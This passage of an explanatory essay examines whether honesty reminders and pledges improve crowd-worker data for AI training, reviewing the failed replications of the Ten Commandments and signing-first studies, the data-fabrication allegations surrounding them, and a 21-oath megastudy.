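# Can moral reminders and honesty pledges improve the human data used to train and evaluate AI?

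## Human data for AI, how it goes wrong, and what a moral prompt is

AI developers rely on people for much of the data they use to train and test their systems. People label images, write example answers, choose the better of two chatbot replies, try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and grade its output. Many work online through crowd-work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where they are paid a small amount per task. The people who post the tasks rarely see the workers, and some workers guess, put in little effort, or use a chatbot to do the work.

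Psychologists have studied moral salience prompts as a remedy for dishonesty. A moral salience prompt is a short text or act, before or during a task, meant to bring honesty to mind. Examples include a reminder, an honesty pledge and a signature at the top of a form. Adding one to a labelling task costs almost nothing, but it can improve the data only to the extent that bad data comes from dishonesty, and only if it changes what people do.

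### Three kinds of human data

The broadest kind of human data is annotation. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use the term to cover labelling (such as drawing a box around each person in a photograph), producing new material (such as a caption for a video), and judging (such as picking the better of two AI replies to the same question). Developers collect many such judgments and train chatbots to give the kind of reply people chose, so careless choices affect how the model later behaves. Annotation also includes written answers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid workers to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words.

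Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its faults. A red-teamer might spend an afternoon trying to talk a chatbot into revealing a stranger's home address, logging each attempt and its result. The log they deliver is useful only if the attempts took place and ended as reported.

To evaluate a model, people grade its outputs, write test questions and set human baselines. A nurse might score a chatbot's medical advice from one to five. For a baseline, volunteers take the same test as the model so the developer can compare their results. A volunteer who consults a chatbot spoils that comparison, even if every answer is right.

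### Five ways the data fails

- Honest error: a worker tries to do the task and gets it wrong, perhaps from fatigue, or from marking a review as positive because it contains the word "great".
- Low effort: a worker guesses, skims or repeats one answer in order to finish sooner.
- Undisclosed LLM use: a worker has a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, do work that the requester wanted from a person, and does not say so.
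- Fabrication: a worker reports something that never happened, such as a red-teaming session nobody held, or claims a qualification they do not have.
- Deliberate manipulation: a worker bends answers to push the result in a chosen direction, for instance by preferring every reply that flatters one political party.

Fabrication and manipulation are deliberate deception, unlike honest error. Low effort is harder to classify. A worker who submits guesses usually knows they are presenting them as judgments, but many people who skim the last fifty items of a batch would not call that lying.

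Some bad labels are nobody's fault. Harvey and colleagues distinguish worker error from ambiguity (the instructions leave the answer open), impossibility (the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows) and subjectivity (the answer depends on the worker's own values). They cite earlier research in which managers treated every disagreement between workers as worker error and refused to pay many of the workers, which was unfair to them and did not improve the data.

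Harvey and colleagues add the annotator's identity as another source of problems, and this category includes LLM use. An AI-written judgment about which reply people prefer is the wrong kind of data, whichever reply the AI picks, because it doesn't record a person's preference. But a worker who harms the dataset this way isn't necessarily dishonest. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating LLM use with cheating, and ask whether text that has passed through a spellchecker should already count as "synthetic". LLM use is dishonest if the requester has banned it or the worker hides it. A worker who translates the instructions with a chatbot deceives nobody if the task has no rule about chatbots, but does deceive the requester if they ticked a box that rules out AI tools.

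Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, offer the most useful vocabulary for this. They write about psychology experiments, but their participants come from the same platforms as many data workers. By "LLM pollution" they mean the involvement of LLMs in online tasks that should measure human responses, and they describe three variants:

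- In Partial LLM Mediation a participant uses an LLM for some of the work, such as translation, smoother wording or ideas. The motive may be innocent or strategic.
- In Full LLM Delegation an AI agent completes the whole study with little or no human oversight. It reads the pages, clicks through the consent form and fills in the answers.
- In LLM Spillover people change their behaviour because they expect LLMs to be about, even if none are. They may trust a partner in an online game less, avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot, or come to regard LLM use as normal.

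The line between mediation and delegation is blurry, but the difference matters for moral prompts. A person who polishes a paragraph with ChatGPT still reads the page with the pledge. Under full delegation, the AI agent may tick the pledge without any person reading it. Spillover is a separate problem, because a notice that forbids AI tools may lead honest workers to think that everyone else is using them. Rilla and colleagues raise this risk and advise a respectful, non-accusatory tone.

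### Four kinds of moral prompt

| Prompt | What the worker does | Possible wording on a labelling platform |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Reads it, or thinks about a moral topic; makes no promise | "Other people will rely on these labels. Honest answers matter, and 'not sure' is an honest answer." |
| Honesty pledge (oath) | Ticks, types or signs a commitment | "I will read each post in full before I label it, and I will not use AI tools." |
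| Signing first | Signs a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form and not at the bottom | "I declare that the hours and labels I enter below are true. Signed: ____" |
| Plain request | Reads what the requester wants | "Please write these answers yourself, without a chatbot." |

Signing first only moves the signature from its usual place at the end of a form to the top, so that people sign before they are tempted to lie rather than after they may have done so. In data work, the natural place for this would be a timesheet or a red-teaming log.

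Honesty pledges vary in what they say. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 of them. The plainest read "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", and others named the exact behaviour at stake, stressed the harm of lying or appealed to honour. Requests also vary in how direct they are. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, one of the two requests asked workers to summarize the abstract "in your own words", while the other asked them directly not to use LLMs.

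A single notice often mixes appeals. Rilla and colleagues suggest starting a study with a statement that explains why authentic answers matter, prohibits AI tools, and ends with "Suspicious responses may be flagged." If workers then behave better, the cause might be conscience, fear of detection, or simply information, since some of them may not have known that the task barred chatbots. Only an experiment that varies the parts of the notice separately can distinguish these causes.

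### Self-concept maintenance

The usual explanation of why a prompt should work comes from Mazar, Amir and Ariely, who set out the theory of self-concept maintenance in 2008. Its core is that people cheat only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A person wants the money that a lie would bring, and also wants to see themselves as honest.
2. Small lies leave that self-image intact more easily than large ones. People often pay no attention to their moral standards while they are busy with something else. They can also file a minor liberty under a kinder heading ("I nearly solved that one"), which Mazar and colleagues call categorization malleability.
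3. The person therefore cheats a little, and stops at about the point where the self-image would begin to suffer.
4. A prompt draws attention back to the standard. The little lie now looks like a lie, the stopping point moves closer to full honesty, and the person cheats less.

This account predicts that many people will cheat slightly and few will cheat as much as they can. It also predicts that a moral prompt will reduce false reports when people have an opportunity to cheat and make no difference when they don't. Wording that removes an excuse ("read each post in full") should work better than a general appeal to honesty, because people need the rule to be somewhat vague to describe their cheating to themselves in kinder terms.

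The theory gives no reason to expect moral prompts to reduce honest mistakes, except by making people work more carefully. It also implies that a prompt would not restrain someone with no honest self-image to protect, such as the operator of a hundred fake accounts. A prompt is most likely to work on a basically decent worker who has been careful all morning and feels entitled to coast through the afternoon.

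### How laboratories measure cheating

Most of the evidence on moral prompts comes from a few short games in which participants can lie for money.

*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes the matrix task in detail. Participants get a sheet of 20 number grids and time themselves for four minutes as they look in each grid for numbers that add up to exactly 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. The researchers don't tell them that half of the grids have no solution. Two randomly chosen participants earn $10 for every grid they report as solved. Some participants keep the sheet and hand in only their claimed total, while others hand in both. If those who keep the sheet claim more on average, the researchers attribute the excess to cheating. They can't tell which individuals cheated, because anyone who claims seven grids may have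 solved seven. In the original experiment, the moral reminder was to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as one could recall.

The die-roll task needs no comparison group. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first throw. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. If everyone were honest, each number would make up about a sixth of the reports. Suppose 600 people play and 210 of them report a five. Chance would produce about 100, so there are about 110 too many, but there is no way to tell who lied. Because a six pays nothing, a shortage of sixes also helps to show how many people lied. The researchers estimated that about 39 percent of the students were honest and about 20 percent lied to get the maximum payment. About another 20 percent were partial liars, who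 claimed more than they had rolled but less than the maximum.

Self-concept maintenance predicts partial lying, but there is another possible explanation. Reporting a four looks less suspicious than reporting a five, so a partial liar may be protecting their reputation with the experimenter rather than their self-image. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested this with a version in which participants took their winnings from an envelope, sealed the remaining coins and dropped them into a box by the door, so nobody could link a person to a claim. Lying rose only a little and partial lies persisted, which favours the self-image explanation without proving it.

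Only the tax-reporting game exposes individuals. In Zickfeld and colleagues' version, participants sorted odd and even numbers against the clock and earned a penny for each second they had left. They then reported their income and paid 35 percent of the reported sum in tax, which went to the Red Cross. The payout was

bonus = actual income − 0.35 × reported income.

Someone who earned £1.00 kept £0.65 if they reported all of it and the full £1.00 if they reported none. The software recorded each person's true income, so Zickfeld and colleagues could calculate compliance as reported income divided by actual income.

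Researchers compare results across such different games using the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small. If both groups follow a bell curve, d = 0.2 means that a random person who saw the prompt would behave more honestly than a random person who did not in about 56 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the prompt had no effect. What a given d means in practice depends on how much individuals vary. In the tax game, Zickfeld and colleagues equated d = 0.15 with about five percentage points of compliance.

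Honesty takes more effort in labelling than in any of these games. A player in a die or tax game knows the true number and gives up a little money by reporting it. An honest labeller has to keep reading carefully for hours and may still not know the right answer. Labellers also face temptation with every item, whereas laboratory participants typically face it once. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that students who repeated the die-roll task were less honest than before, which suggests that a prompt shown only at the start of a long job may not be enough.

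The die roll is also designed so that no individual can be caught lying, whereas a labelling firm can catch some careless workers individually by hiding gold questions, items whose answers it already knows, among the ordinary ones. But the firm cannot tell from a correct answer to a gold question whether a person or a chatbot supplied it.

### Four positions

Mazar and colleagues originally claimed that a reminder of morality is enough to reduce cheating. Other researchers favour pledges that name the exact behaviour in question, while sceptics say pledges do nothing or backfire. A fourth group would rely on checks, consequences and payment rules that make honest effort the best-paid option, rather than on appeals to conscience.

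## The claim that a reminder of morality reduces cheating, and its failed replications

The case for moral reminders rested on two papers. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely published the Ten Commandments experiment. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it first. The papers offered an explanation of why decent people cheat and a remedy that any office could quickly try.

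### The original results

Mazar and colleagues recruited 229 participants. Before the matrix task, some recalled the Ten Commandments, while others named ten books they had read in high school. Verschuere and colleagues give the average number of matrices solved in each group:

| | Recalled ten books | Recalled the Ten Commandments |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the sheet and reported a total | 4.22 | 2.77 |
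| Handed in the sheet for the experimenters to score | 3.06 | 3.12 |

Among people who could not cheat, the reminder made almost no difference, so it had not changed how well they did the puzzles. Among people who could cheat, it lowered the average number of matrices they claimed to have solved by 1.45 (d = 0.48). The reminded group claimed no more than the people whose sheets the experimenters scored, which, taken at face value, means that a short memory exercise eliminated cheating.

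The size of the effect also gave some reason for caution. Without a reminder, people who could cheat claimed 1.16 more matrices than the group that handed in its sheets, so a reminder could remove only about 1.16 matrices of cheating. The measured reduction was 1.45, and the excess was probably due to chance. The two groups that could cheat had only 50 and 56 members, and the 95 percent interval for the effect ran from 0.29 to 2.61 matrices.

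Shu and colleagues tested whether signing a form before filling it in makes people more honest. They ran two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 students, and a field study of 13,488 customers of an American car insurer. In the first experiment, students had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, earning a dollar for each one they solved, and then threw their worksheets away. They didn't know that each worksheet had a unique identifier, which let the researchers check later who had lied. The students then reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. A third signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of the form, a third signed it at the bottom, and a third signed nothing.

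*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), a post on the research-fraud blog Data Colada, repeats the published results. Of the students who signed at the bottom, 79 percent exaggerated their score, compared with 37 percent of those who signed at the top. The average exaggeration was 3.94 puzzles for students who signed at the bottom and 0.77 for those who signed at the top, and their claimed travel costs were $9.62 and $5.27, respectively.

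In the field study, customers reported their cars' odometer readings on a form that they signed at either the top or the bottom. Insurers often charge less for cars with low mileage, so drivers have a reason to under-report. Customers who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles of driving (10.3 percent) than those who signed at the bottom, and Shu and colleagues took this as a sign of greater honesty.

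The strongest argument for signing first drew on both laboratory and insurance data. In the laboratory, the researchers could see exactly who lied, and signing first made a very large difference. The difference in the insurance study was smaller (d = 0.20), but it appeared among thousands of ordinary customers filling in a real form. Self-concept maintenance offered an explanation for both results, since a signature at the top would remind people of honesty before they had written a lie and excused it.

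Governments had good reason to be interested. The US tax agency estimated that taxpayers under-reported more than $387 billion a year, and moving a signature requires no new law or extra inspectors. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that advocates promoted the change as a "quick win". Policy recommendations to President Obama also cited the Ten Commandments experiment as a foundation of self-concept maintenance theory, according to Verschuere and colleagues.

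### Twenty-five laboratories repeat the Ten Commandments experiment

By April 2018 other publications had cited the 2008 paper more than 1,600 times, but Verschuere and colleagues found no direct replication of the experiment. They organised one in 25 laboratories, mostly in Europe and North America, and analysed data from 5,786 participants. Mazar, Amir and Ariely supplied their materials and approved the final protocol. The laboratories registered their plans in advance and tested students in groups of at least 50 so that nobody would feel watched.

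The primary analysis covered 4,674 participants at the 19 laboratories that met the entry criteria or had received an exception before anyone saw the data. Among people who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments reported 0.11 *more* matrices than those who had recalled books. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even a reduction of 0.09 would be only about a sixteenth of the original effect.

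The conclusion was the same under stricter and looser rules about which laboratories to include. The reminded group reported solving 0.17 more matrices across all 25 laboratories, and 0.07 more across the ten that met every criterion without an exception. Results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance, and the reminder worked no better where participants were more religious. This is evidence against the idea that averaging hides an effect of the Commandments on believers.

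A defender of the original claim could reply that there was little cheating for a reminder to reduce. Among participants who had recalled books, those who could cheat reported solving only 0.15 more matrices than those who could not, and the interval included zero.

Verschuere and colleagues also made a second comparison using the original study's method, which counted only verified answers for participants who handed in their sheets. By that measure, participants who could cheat claimed 0.56 more matrices than those who handed in their sheets after recalling books, and 0.83 more after recalling the Commandments. Some of this gap may not be cheating, because participants who handed in their sheets got no credit for a matrix they had solved if they forgot to circle the numbers. If the gap reflects cheating, the reminder failed to reduce it. If it doesn't, the replication was a weak test of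 whether reminders reduce cheating, though it still failed to reproduce the original result.

The replication also differed from the original in other ways. Mazar and colleagues had tested students at an elite university more than ten years earlier, and they had no record of the other tasks in the original booklet, so the replication used new ones. They had agreed that there was no reason to expect the new tasks to interfere. An effect that depended on such details would be of little use to a labelling company, which can't control what its workers do before they start labelling.

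The source of the original data is also disputed. The encyclopaedia entry *Dan Ariely*, copied from Wikipedia, reports that Ariely said the data were collected at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the help of Aimee Drolet Rossi. According to the entry, Rossi denies having run the study and the university says it did not take place there. This account is second-hand and needs caution, but the replication's result doesn't depend on it.

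### Signing first compared with signing last

Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Max Bazerman began their tests of signing first because they wanted to reduce cheating online and expected an early signature to help. After repeated failures, they invited Bazerman's co-authors on the 2012 paper to join them in a direct replication, and all of them did. Their paper reports five conceptual replications, which tested the same idea with different procedures on 4,559 people, and one direct replication with 1,235.

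| Study | Task | Participants | Number | Size of the difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rolling a die | Community members at a laboratory | 444 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Unscrambling words | Community members at a laboratory | 408 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Unscrambling words | Mechanical Turk workers | 442 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Unscrambling words | Mechanical Turk workers | 743 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Unscrambling words | New Mechanical Turk workers | 2,522 | 0.01 |
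| 6 | Number puzzles and tax form | Community members and students at laboratories | 1,235 | 0.04 |

For comparison, the differences in the two original laboratory experiments were 1.05 and 0.53.

In study 1, participants rolled a 12-sided die twice in private and received as many tickets in a raffle for $50 prizes as the total they reported. Honest reports would average 13. People who signed first reported 14.76 on average, and people who did not sign first reported 14.48. Both groups exaggerated a little, and those who signed first exaggerated slightly more, contrary to the theory.

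Studies 2 to 5 used scrambled words to identify individual liars. Some of the words had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than was possible had lied. In study 2, participants had three minutes for ten words at a dollar each, and they reported and signed either on paper or on a computer. The other three studies took place on Mechanical Turk, where people drew their signature with a trackpad. Study 5 admitted only workers who had completed fewer than 100 tasks, because more experienced workers might have heard of the technique. Signing first did not change the share of people who cheated or the amount they claimed in any of these studies.

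Study 6 repeated the first experiment of the 2012 paper, which had produced the largest effect. Participants solved puzzles, filled in the tax form, and could earn up to $40 on top of a small fee. Kristal and colleagues preregistered three outcomes: the share of participants who cheated, the amount of cheating, and the travel expenses claimed. Signing first improved none of them. In the comparison group, 56 percent overstated their results, so the objection that weakens the Ten Commandments replication, that there was too little cheating to reduce, doesn't apply here.

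Kristal and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, because failing to find an effect isn't the same as having evidence that there is none. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means that the observed results are ten times as probable if signing first does nothing as they are under the rival hypothesis that it has an effect. The factors favouring no effect were between 6.25 and 20 in studies 2 to 5, and between 7.7 and 12.5 for the three outcomes of study 6.

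These Bayes factors depend on the rival hypothesis Kristal and colleagues chose. It allowed for effects as large as those in the original paper, so the Bayes factors are better evidence against a big effect than against a tiny one. For small effects, their analysis combining all six studies is more useful. It gave an 88 percent probability that the true effect lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which they describe as suggestive rather than conclusive. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in any single project.

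The researchers also looked for conditions under which signing first might work. They compared typing with handwriting, spoken with written instructions, laboratory participants with online workers, and ordinary forms with an official-looking tax form. They also varied the task and the sum of money, and the share of people who cheated ranged from 23 to 56 percent. Signing first did not work under any of these conditions.

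All five original authors signed the 2020 paper, so it is also their reply to the failed replications. In it, they now question their laboratory results, which they say may have come from small samples or poor supervision. They advise practitioners to stop using the technique.

In studies 2 to 6, everyone in the main comparison signed the same declaration and only its position changed, so these experiments can't show whether a declaration is better than none. Study 1 and the first experiment of 2012 did include people who signed nothing, and they behaved much like those who signed at the bottom. The original authors also mention an unpublished experiment in which signing first worked better than having no declaration. They consider this too little evidence to judge honesty pledges in general, so they limit their conclusion to the position of the signature.

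### How the insurance data gave itself away

Kristal and colleagues did not repeat the insurance study, but they found that its two groups differed before the experiment began. The cars of customers who would later sign at the bottom had an average of about 75,000 miles on the odometer, compared with about 60,000 for customers who would later sign at the top. With more than 13,000 customers, random assignment should have made the groups almost identical. The gap was about six times as large as the effect reported in the 2012 paper. Kristal and colleagues suspected that randomisation had failed, and they put the data online.

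A group of researchers who remain anonymous downloaded the file and concluded, for several independent reasons, that someone had fabricated the data. They published their analysis in August 2021 with Data Colada, which Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons run.

The first is the distribution of miles driven, the difference between each car's earlier odometer reading and the one on the experimental form. In real records, most drivers cover a moderate distance and a few cover very little or a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car on each policy, 115 customers had driven less than 500 miles, 134 had driven between 10,000 and 10,500, and 126 had driven between 49,500 and 50,000. Nobody had driven more than 50,000. A spreadsheet's random number function produces this pattern when its range is set to 0 to 50,000.

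The second reason is the absence of rounding. People often round large numbers when they write them by hand, and the earlier odometer readings contained many multiples of 100 and 1,000. The later readings, which customers had supposedly also written by hand, contained no more of these multiples than chance would produce.

The third reason is that the file used two fonts, and entries in one had near-duplicates in the other. In the column of earlier readings for the first car, 6,744 entries were in Calibri and 6,744 were in Cambria. Each of the 22 customers in Calibri with four cars had a match in Cambria whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. The researchers ran a million simulations, and chance never made the two halves of the file so similar. The Calibri readings also included many round numbers, while the Cambria readings did not. These patterns are what one would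 expect if someone had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number below 1,000 to each reading.

Data Colada believes that someone doubled the number of customers in this way and then generated all the later readings at random. If so, about half of the 13,488 customers were altered copies, and the published result depends on mileages that no driver supplied. Data Colada could not determine how the forger produced the difference between the two groups.

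Data Colada could not tell from the data who had forged them. Because Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, Data Colada believed the forger was Ariely himself, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the insurer. Ariely is listed in the file's properties as its creator. When he first sent the file to Mazar in 2011, she noticed that the effect was the opposite of the one predicted. Ariely told her that he had accidentally switched the meaning of the two conditions while relabelling them, and she switched them back.

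Ariely denies fabricating the data. He has said that he only passed on the insurer's file and had no part in collecting or entering the records (Ethier, 2026, *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data*). In 2024 he said that a confidential investigation by Duke University, his employer, had found that he did not knowingly falsify data but should have checked it more carefully. Duke has declined to confirm this.

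A journal has since retracted another of Ariely's papers, a 2002 study of deadlines that did not concern honesty. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that the retraction came in September 2026, days after Data Colada published evidence of tampering. Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said he could not resolve them from his records or memory.

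### The first laboratory experiment and the Harvard case

In 2023 Data Colada published separate evidence about the first laboratory experiment in the signing paper. Data Colada reported that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data. The spreadsheet was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, except for a few rows that were out of sequence or duplicated. Eight of these rows belonged to the two groups that signed, and all eight were among the most extreme results in their group, in the direction the hypothesis predicted.

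Uri and colleagues then looked at a hidden part of the Excel file, which records the order in which the program calculates its formulas. Moving a row doesn't change its place in that order, so the record can show where the row used to be. Participant 7, for instance, was in the group that signed at the bottom, but the record placed that row between participants 3 and 10 in the group that signed nothing, where it would belong in a properly sorted sheet. They concluded that someone had moved rows by hand from one group to another.

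More evidence came out after Gino sued Harvard University, where she was a professor, and the Data Colada bloggers. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, summarises a report by Julian Ackert, a forensic analyst whom Harvard hired. According to Ackert's timeline, a research assistant emailed Gino the results of the experiment on a Friday in July 2010, and Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, she sent her co-authors results from a version that had 101 participants instead of 98 and many altered values. Nine days after that, the assistant happened to send the original data again. Simonsohn was a defendant in the lawsuit, so he is not neutral, but the timeline comes from a document that Harvard filed in court.

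Gino has sworn that the allegations of data fabrication and evidence destruction are "false and unfounded". In 2023 she presented another file, which matched the published results, and called it the correct dataset. Ackert concluded that someone had backdated it. Gino says the file is genuine and that she found it among materials from her former office.

The journal has retracted the signing paper. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard had told the journal the study was "invalid due to alteration of the data". Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against the university without a trial. The judge emphasised that he had not determined whether Gino committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

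Later in November, Gino asked the judge to reconsider her claim for breach of contract, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026). Harvard is still countersuing her for defamation, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset. The court also has to decide whether to penalise her for allegedly destroying evidence. None of these decisions will change what is known about signing first, because the 2020 experiments used new data.

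### What governments found

With the insurance study discredited, the remaining field evidence on signatures comes from three government trials, which Kristal and colleagues describe. The trials made different comparisons, and only one tested the effect of signing first.

- A local authority in the United Kingdom compared a declaration and signature at the top of a form with the same declaration and signature at the bottom. It found no significant difference.
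- In Guatemala, researchers added a signature to a pop-up box that taxpayers had to complete before they reached their tax form. The comparison group saw no such prompt, and both groups signed at the end of the form as usual. The extra signature had no detectable effect.
- In the United States, officials added a signature at the start of a form on which government vendors declare their sales. The existing form had no signature prompt. The median amount declared went up, but the published summary gave no further statistics.

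Only the American trial found an effect, and advocates of signing first could easily misread it. The comparison group signed nothing, so the increase might come from signing at all rather than from signing first. Vendors may also have taken the signature as a warning that someone would hold them to their figures. The Guatemalan trial resembles the American one more than the British one, and it found no effect, although people may pay little attention to a pop-up box that they want to get past.

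Even a small change to a form takes time and money. Whillans worked with a local government that spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move the signature line.

### What is left of the claim

The evidence against signing first is strong, and much of it comes from the kind of people who do data work. Studies 3 to 5 of Kristal and colleagues included 3,707 Mechanical Turk workers, and signing first did not make them more honest about their results. A labelling company that moves the declaration from the bottom of its timesheets to the top should expect no benefit.

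The finding that recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating also failed to replicate, although this failure is slightly less conclusive because there was little cheating in the replication. There is no good reason to begin a labelling task with a religious memory exercise, or to expect much from a vague moral reminder unrelated to the work.

The theory of self-concept maintenance has more support than the two techniques it inspired. Players in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's dice experiment in Zurich told partial lies, as the theory predicts. People may well protect an honest self-image even if neither a list of Commandments nor an early signature affects it. But the theory has lost its best-known evidence that a prompt can reduce cheating, and its supporters need new experiments to show that any prompt does.

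These studies don't settle whether people behave more honestly after making an explicit promise than without one. Verschuere and colleagues suggest testing non-religious prompts such as an honour pledge, and Kristal and colleagues suggest stronger appeals to a person's identity. A pledge that names the forbidden behaviour differs from both failed techniques because it tells people what would count as cheating in the task they are about to do. Zickfeld and colleagues tested that idea directly by comparing 21 oaths.

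## The case for specifically worded honesty pledges

Supporters of honesty pledges say that a pledge reduces cheating if it names the act people will be tempted to be dishonest about and if people make it shortly before the temptation arises. This claim is narrow enough that they can accept every failed replication of the Ten Commandments and signing-first experiments.

Sebastian Hafenbrädl, who co-authored the largest experimental study of honesty pledges, advises managers in an IESE Business School guide to avoid general pledges. He tells them to spell out the behaviour they want, define words such as "correctly", and put the pledge right before the report it covers.

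Eyal Peer and Yuval Feldman, who study regulation, argue in a summary hosted by NYU that authorities that don't trust people's self-reports burden everyone, including the honest majority, with paperwork and inspections. They say a good pledge would let authorities relax some of those checks, but admit that lighter monitoring may also tempt some people to cheat. A labelling company faces the same choice, since it pays for every duplicate label and hidden test item.

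Price is a large part of the appeal. A sentence on a form costs so little that even a small improvement would repay it.

### Twenty-one oaths in one experiment

Earlier pledge experiments differed in wording, task and payment, so it was hard to say why some pledges worked and others failed. To address this, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, ran a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many treatments on the same population with the same measure of success. A group of 44 researchers proposed 98 interventions, removed duplicates, rated the remaining 63 and chose 20 oaths. They added a plain baseline oath and a control group that took no oath.

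The final sample of 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, all recruited from Prolific, played the tax game, in which a 35 percent tax went to the Red Cross. Some took their oath before they sorted numbers for pay, and others just before they reported their income. Half ticked a box, and half retyped the text from an image so that they couldn't paste it. Anyone could continue without committing, but only about 2 percent did.

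The preprint by Zickfeld and colleagues gives results for every oath. These are the control group and five of the 21:

| Oath | Average compliance | Under-reported income | Reported no income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 82.3% | 31.3% | 9.4% |
| Baseline: "I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% | 8.4% |
| Specific behaviour: honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% | 4.8% |
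| Misreporting forbidden: "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Character: "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | 7.7% |
| Trust: "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% | 9.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The best was the oath that named the act of reporting income from the sorting task. It reduced the share of people who under-reported by about two-fifths, and the share of tax lost to evasion fell from 21.9 to 11.6 percent. (The raw averages in the table differ by 7.4 points. The figure of 8.5 comes from a statistical model that allows for the many people who report either everything or nothing.)

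The other successful oaths took varied approaches. One called dishonest reporting a fraudulent way of getting undeserved money, and another described honesty as all-or-nothing. Two cited what other people do or approve of. Two emphasized harm to the Red Cross or to people in need. One appealed to personal responsibility, and the tenth, written by ChatGPT, was a long text that mixed several of these themes. Oaths about honour, empathy and trust added little or nothing.

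### How much the wording matters

On average, the 21 oaths had a small effect, raising compliance by 3.9 points (d = 0.09). The best oath reached d = 0.20, but the top result among 21 is usually partly due to chance. Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for this "winner's curse" by pulling the extreme results towards the average, which reduced the best oath's estimated effect to d = 0.17, a gain of 7.4 points.

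Average compliance was higher with each of the 21 oaths than in the control group, but these comparisons are not independent because they all used the same control group of 953 people. That group's average has a margin of error of about two points either way. If its members happened to be slightly less honest than usual, every oath would look slightly more effective than it is.

The evidence that a specific oath works better than a plain one is weaker than the headline suggests. In the statistical model, the specific oath scored 5.2 points above the baseline oath, and "misreporting is forbidden" scored 4.4 points above it, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the 20 comparisons. Still, the oaths differed from one another by more than chance would explain. The seven-point gap between the specific oath and the trust oath is about five times its standard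 error, by a rough calculation from the published averages. So a badly chosen theme can clearly make a pledge ineffective, but the gain from improving a plain one remains uncertain.

Experts could not predict which oaths would work best. Thirty-four of the researchers on the project forecast the effect of each oath, and the correlation between their average forecasts and the results was 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for laypeople was 0.18. The researchers were much better than laypeople at predicting the general size of the effects, with an average error of 3.5 points compared with 8.8. A company that writes a pledge for its labellers should therefore test a few versions instead of relying on the drafter's judgment.

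Two other parts of the supporters' advice, retyping the oath and taking it directly before reporting, received little support. People who retyped their oath complied only slightly more than people who ticked a box (86.7 against 85.8 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. Compliance was 87.4 percent among people who took the oath directly before reporting and 85.0 percent among those who took it earlier. That difference was real but smaller than the five percentage points the researchers had set as the smallest difference that would matter to them.

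The timing result is weak evidence about long jobs. The sorting task had four rounds of at most 30 seconds, so even the "earlier" oath came only a few minutes before the temptation. Le Maux and Necker (2023), in *Honesty Nudges*, also concluded that content matters but timing does not.

The stakes were also low. Average earnings were 49 pence, so a typical participant could gain about 17 pence by reporting nothing. Just over half of the participants guessed what the study was about, and some may have behaved well because they knew researchers were studying honesty. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the study, said researchers now need to replicate the findings on the effective oaths in other cultures and in the field.

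Mazar and Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted signing paper, are among the megastudy's many authors, but Zickfeld alone managed and analysed the data. The team registered its main plans in advance and put the data and code online, so outsiders can check the result in a way nobody could check the insurance study before 2020.

### Ticking, copying and signing

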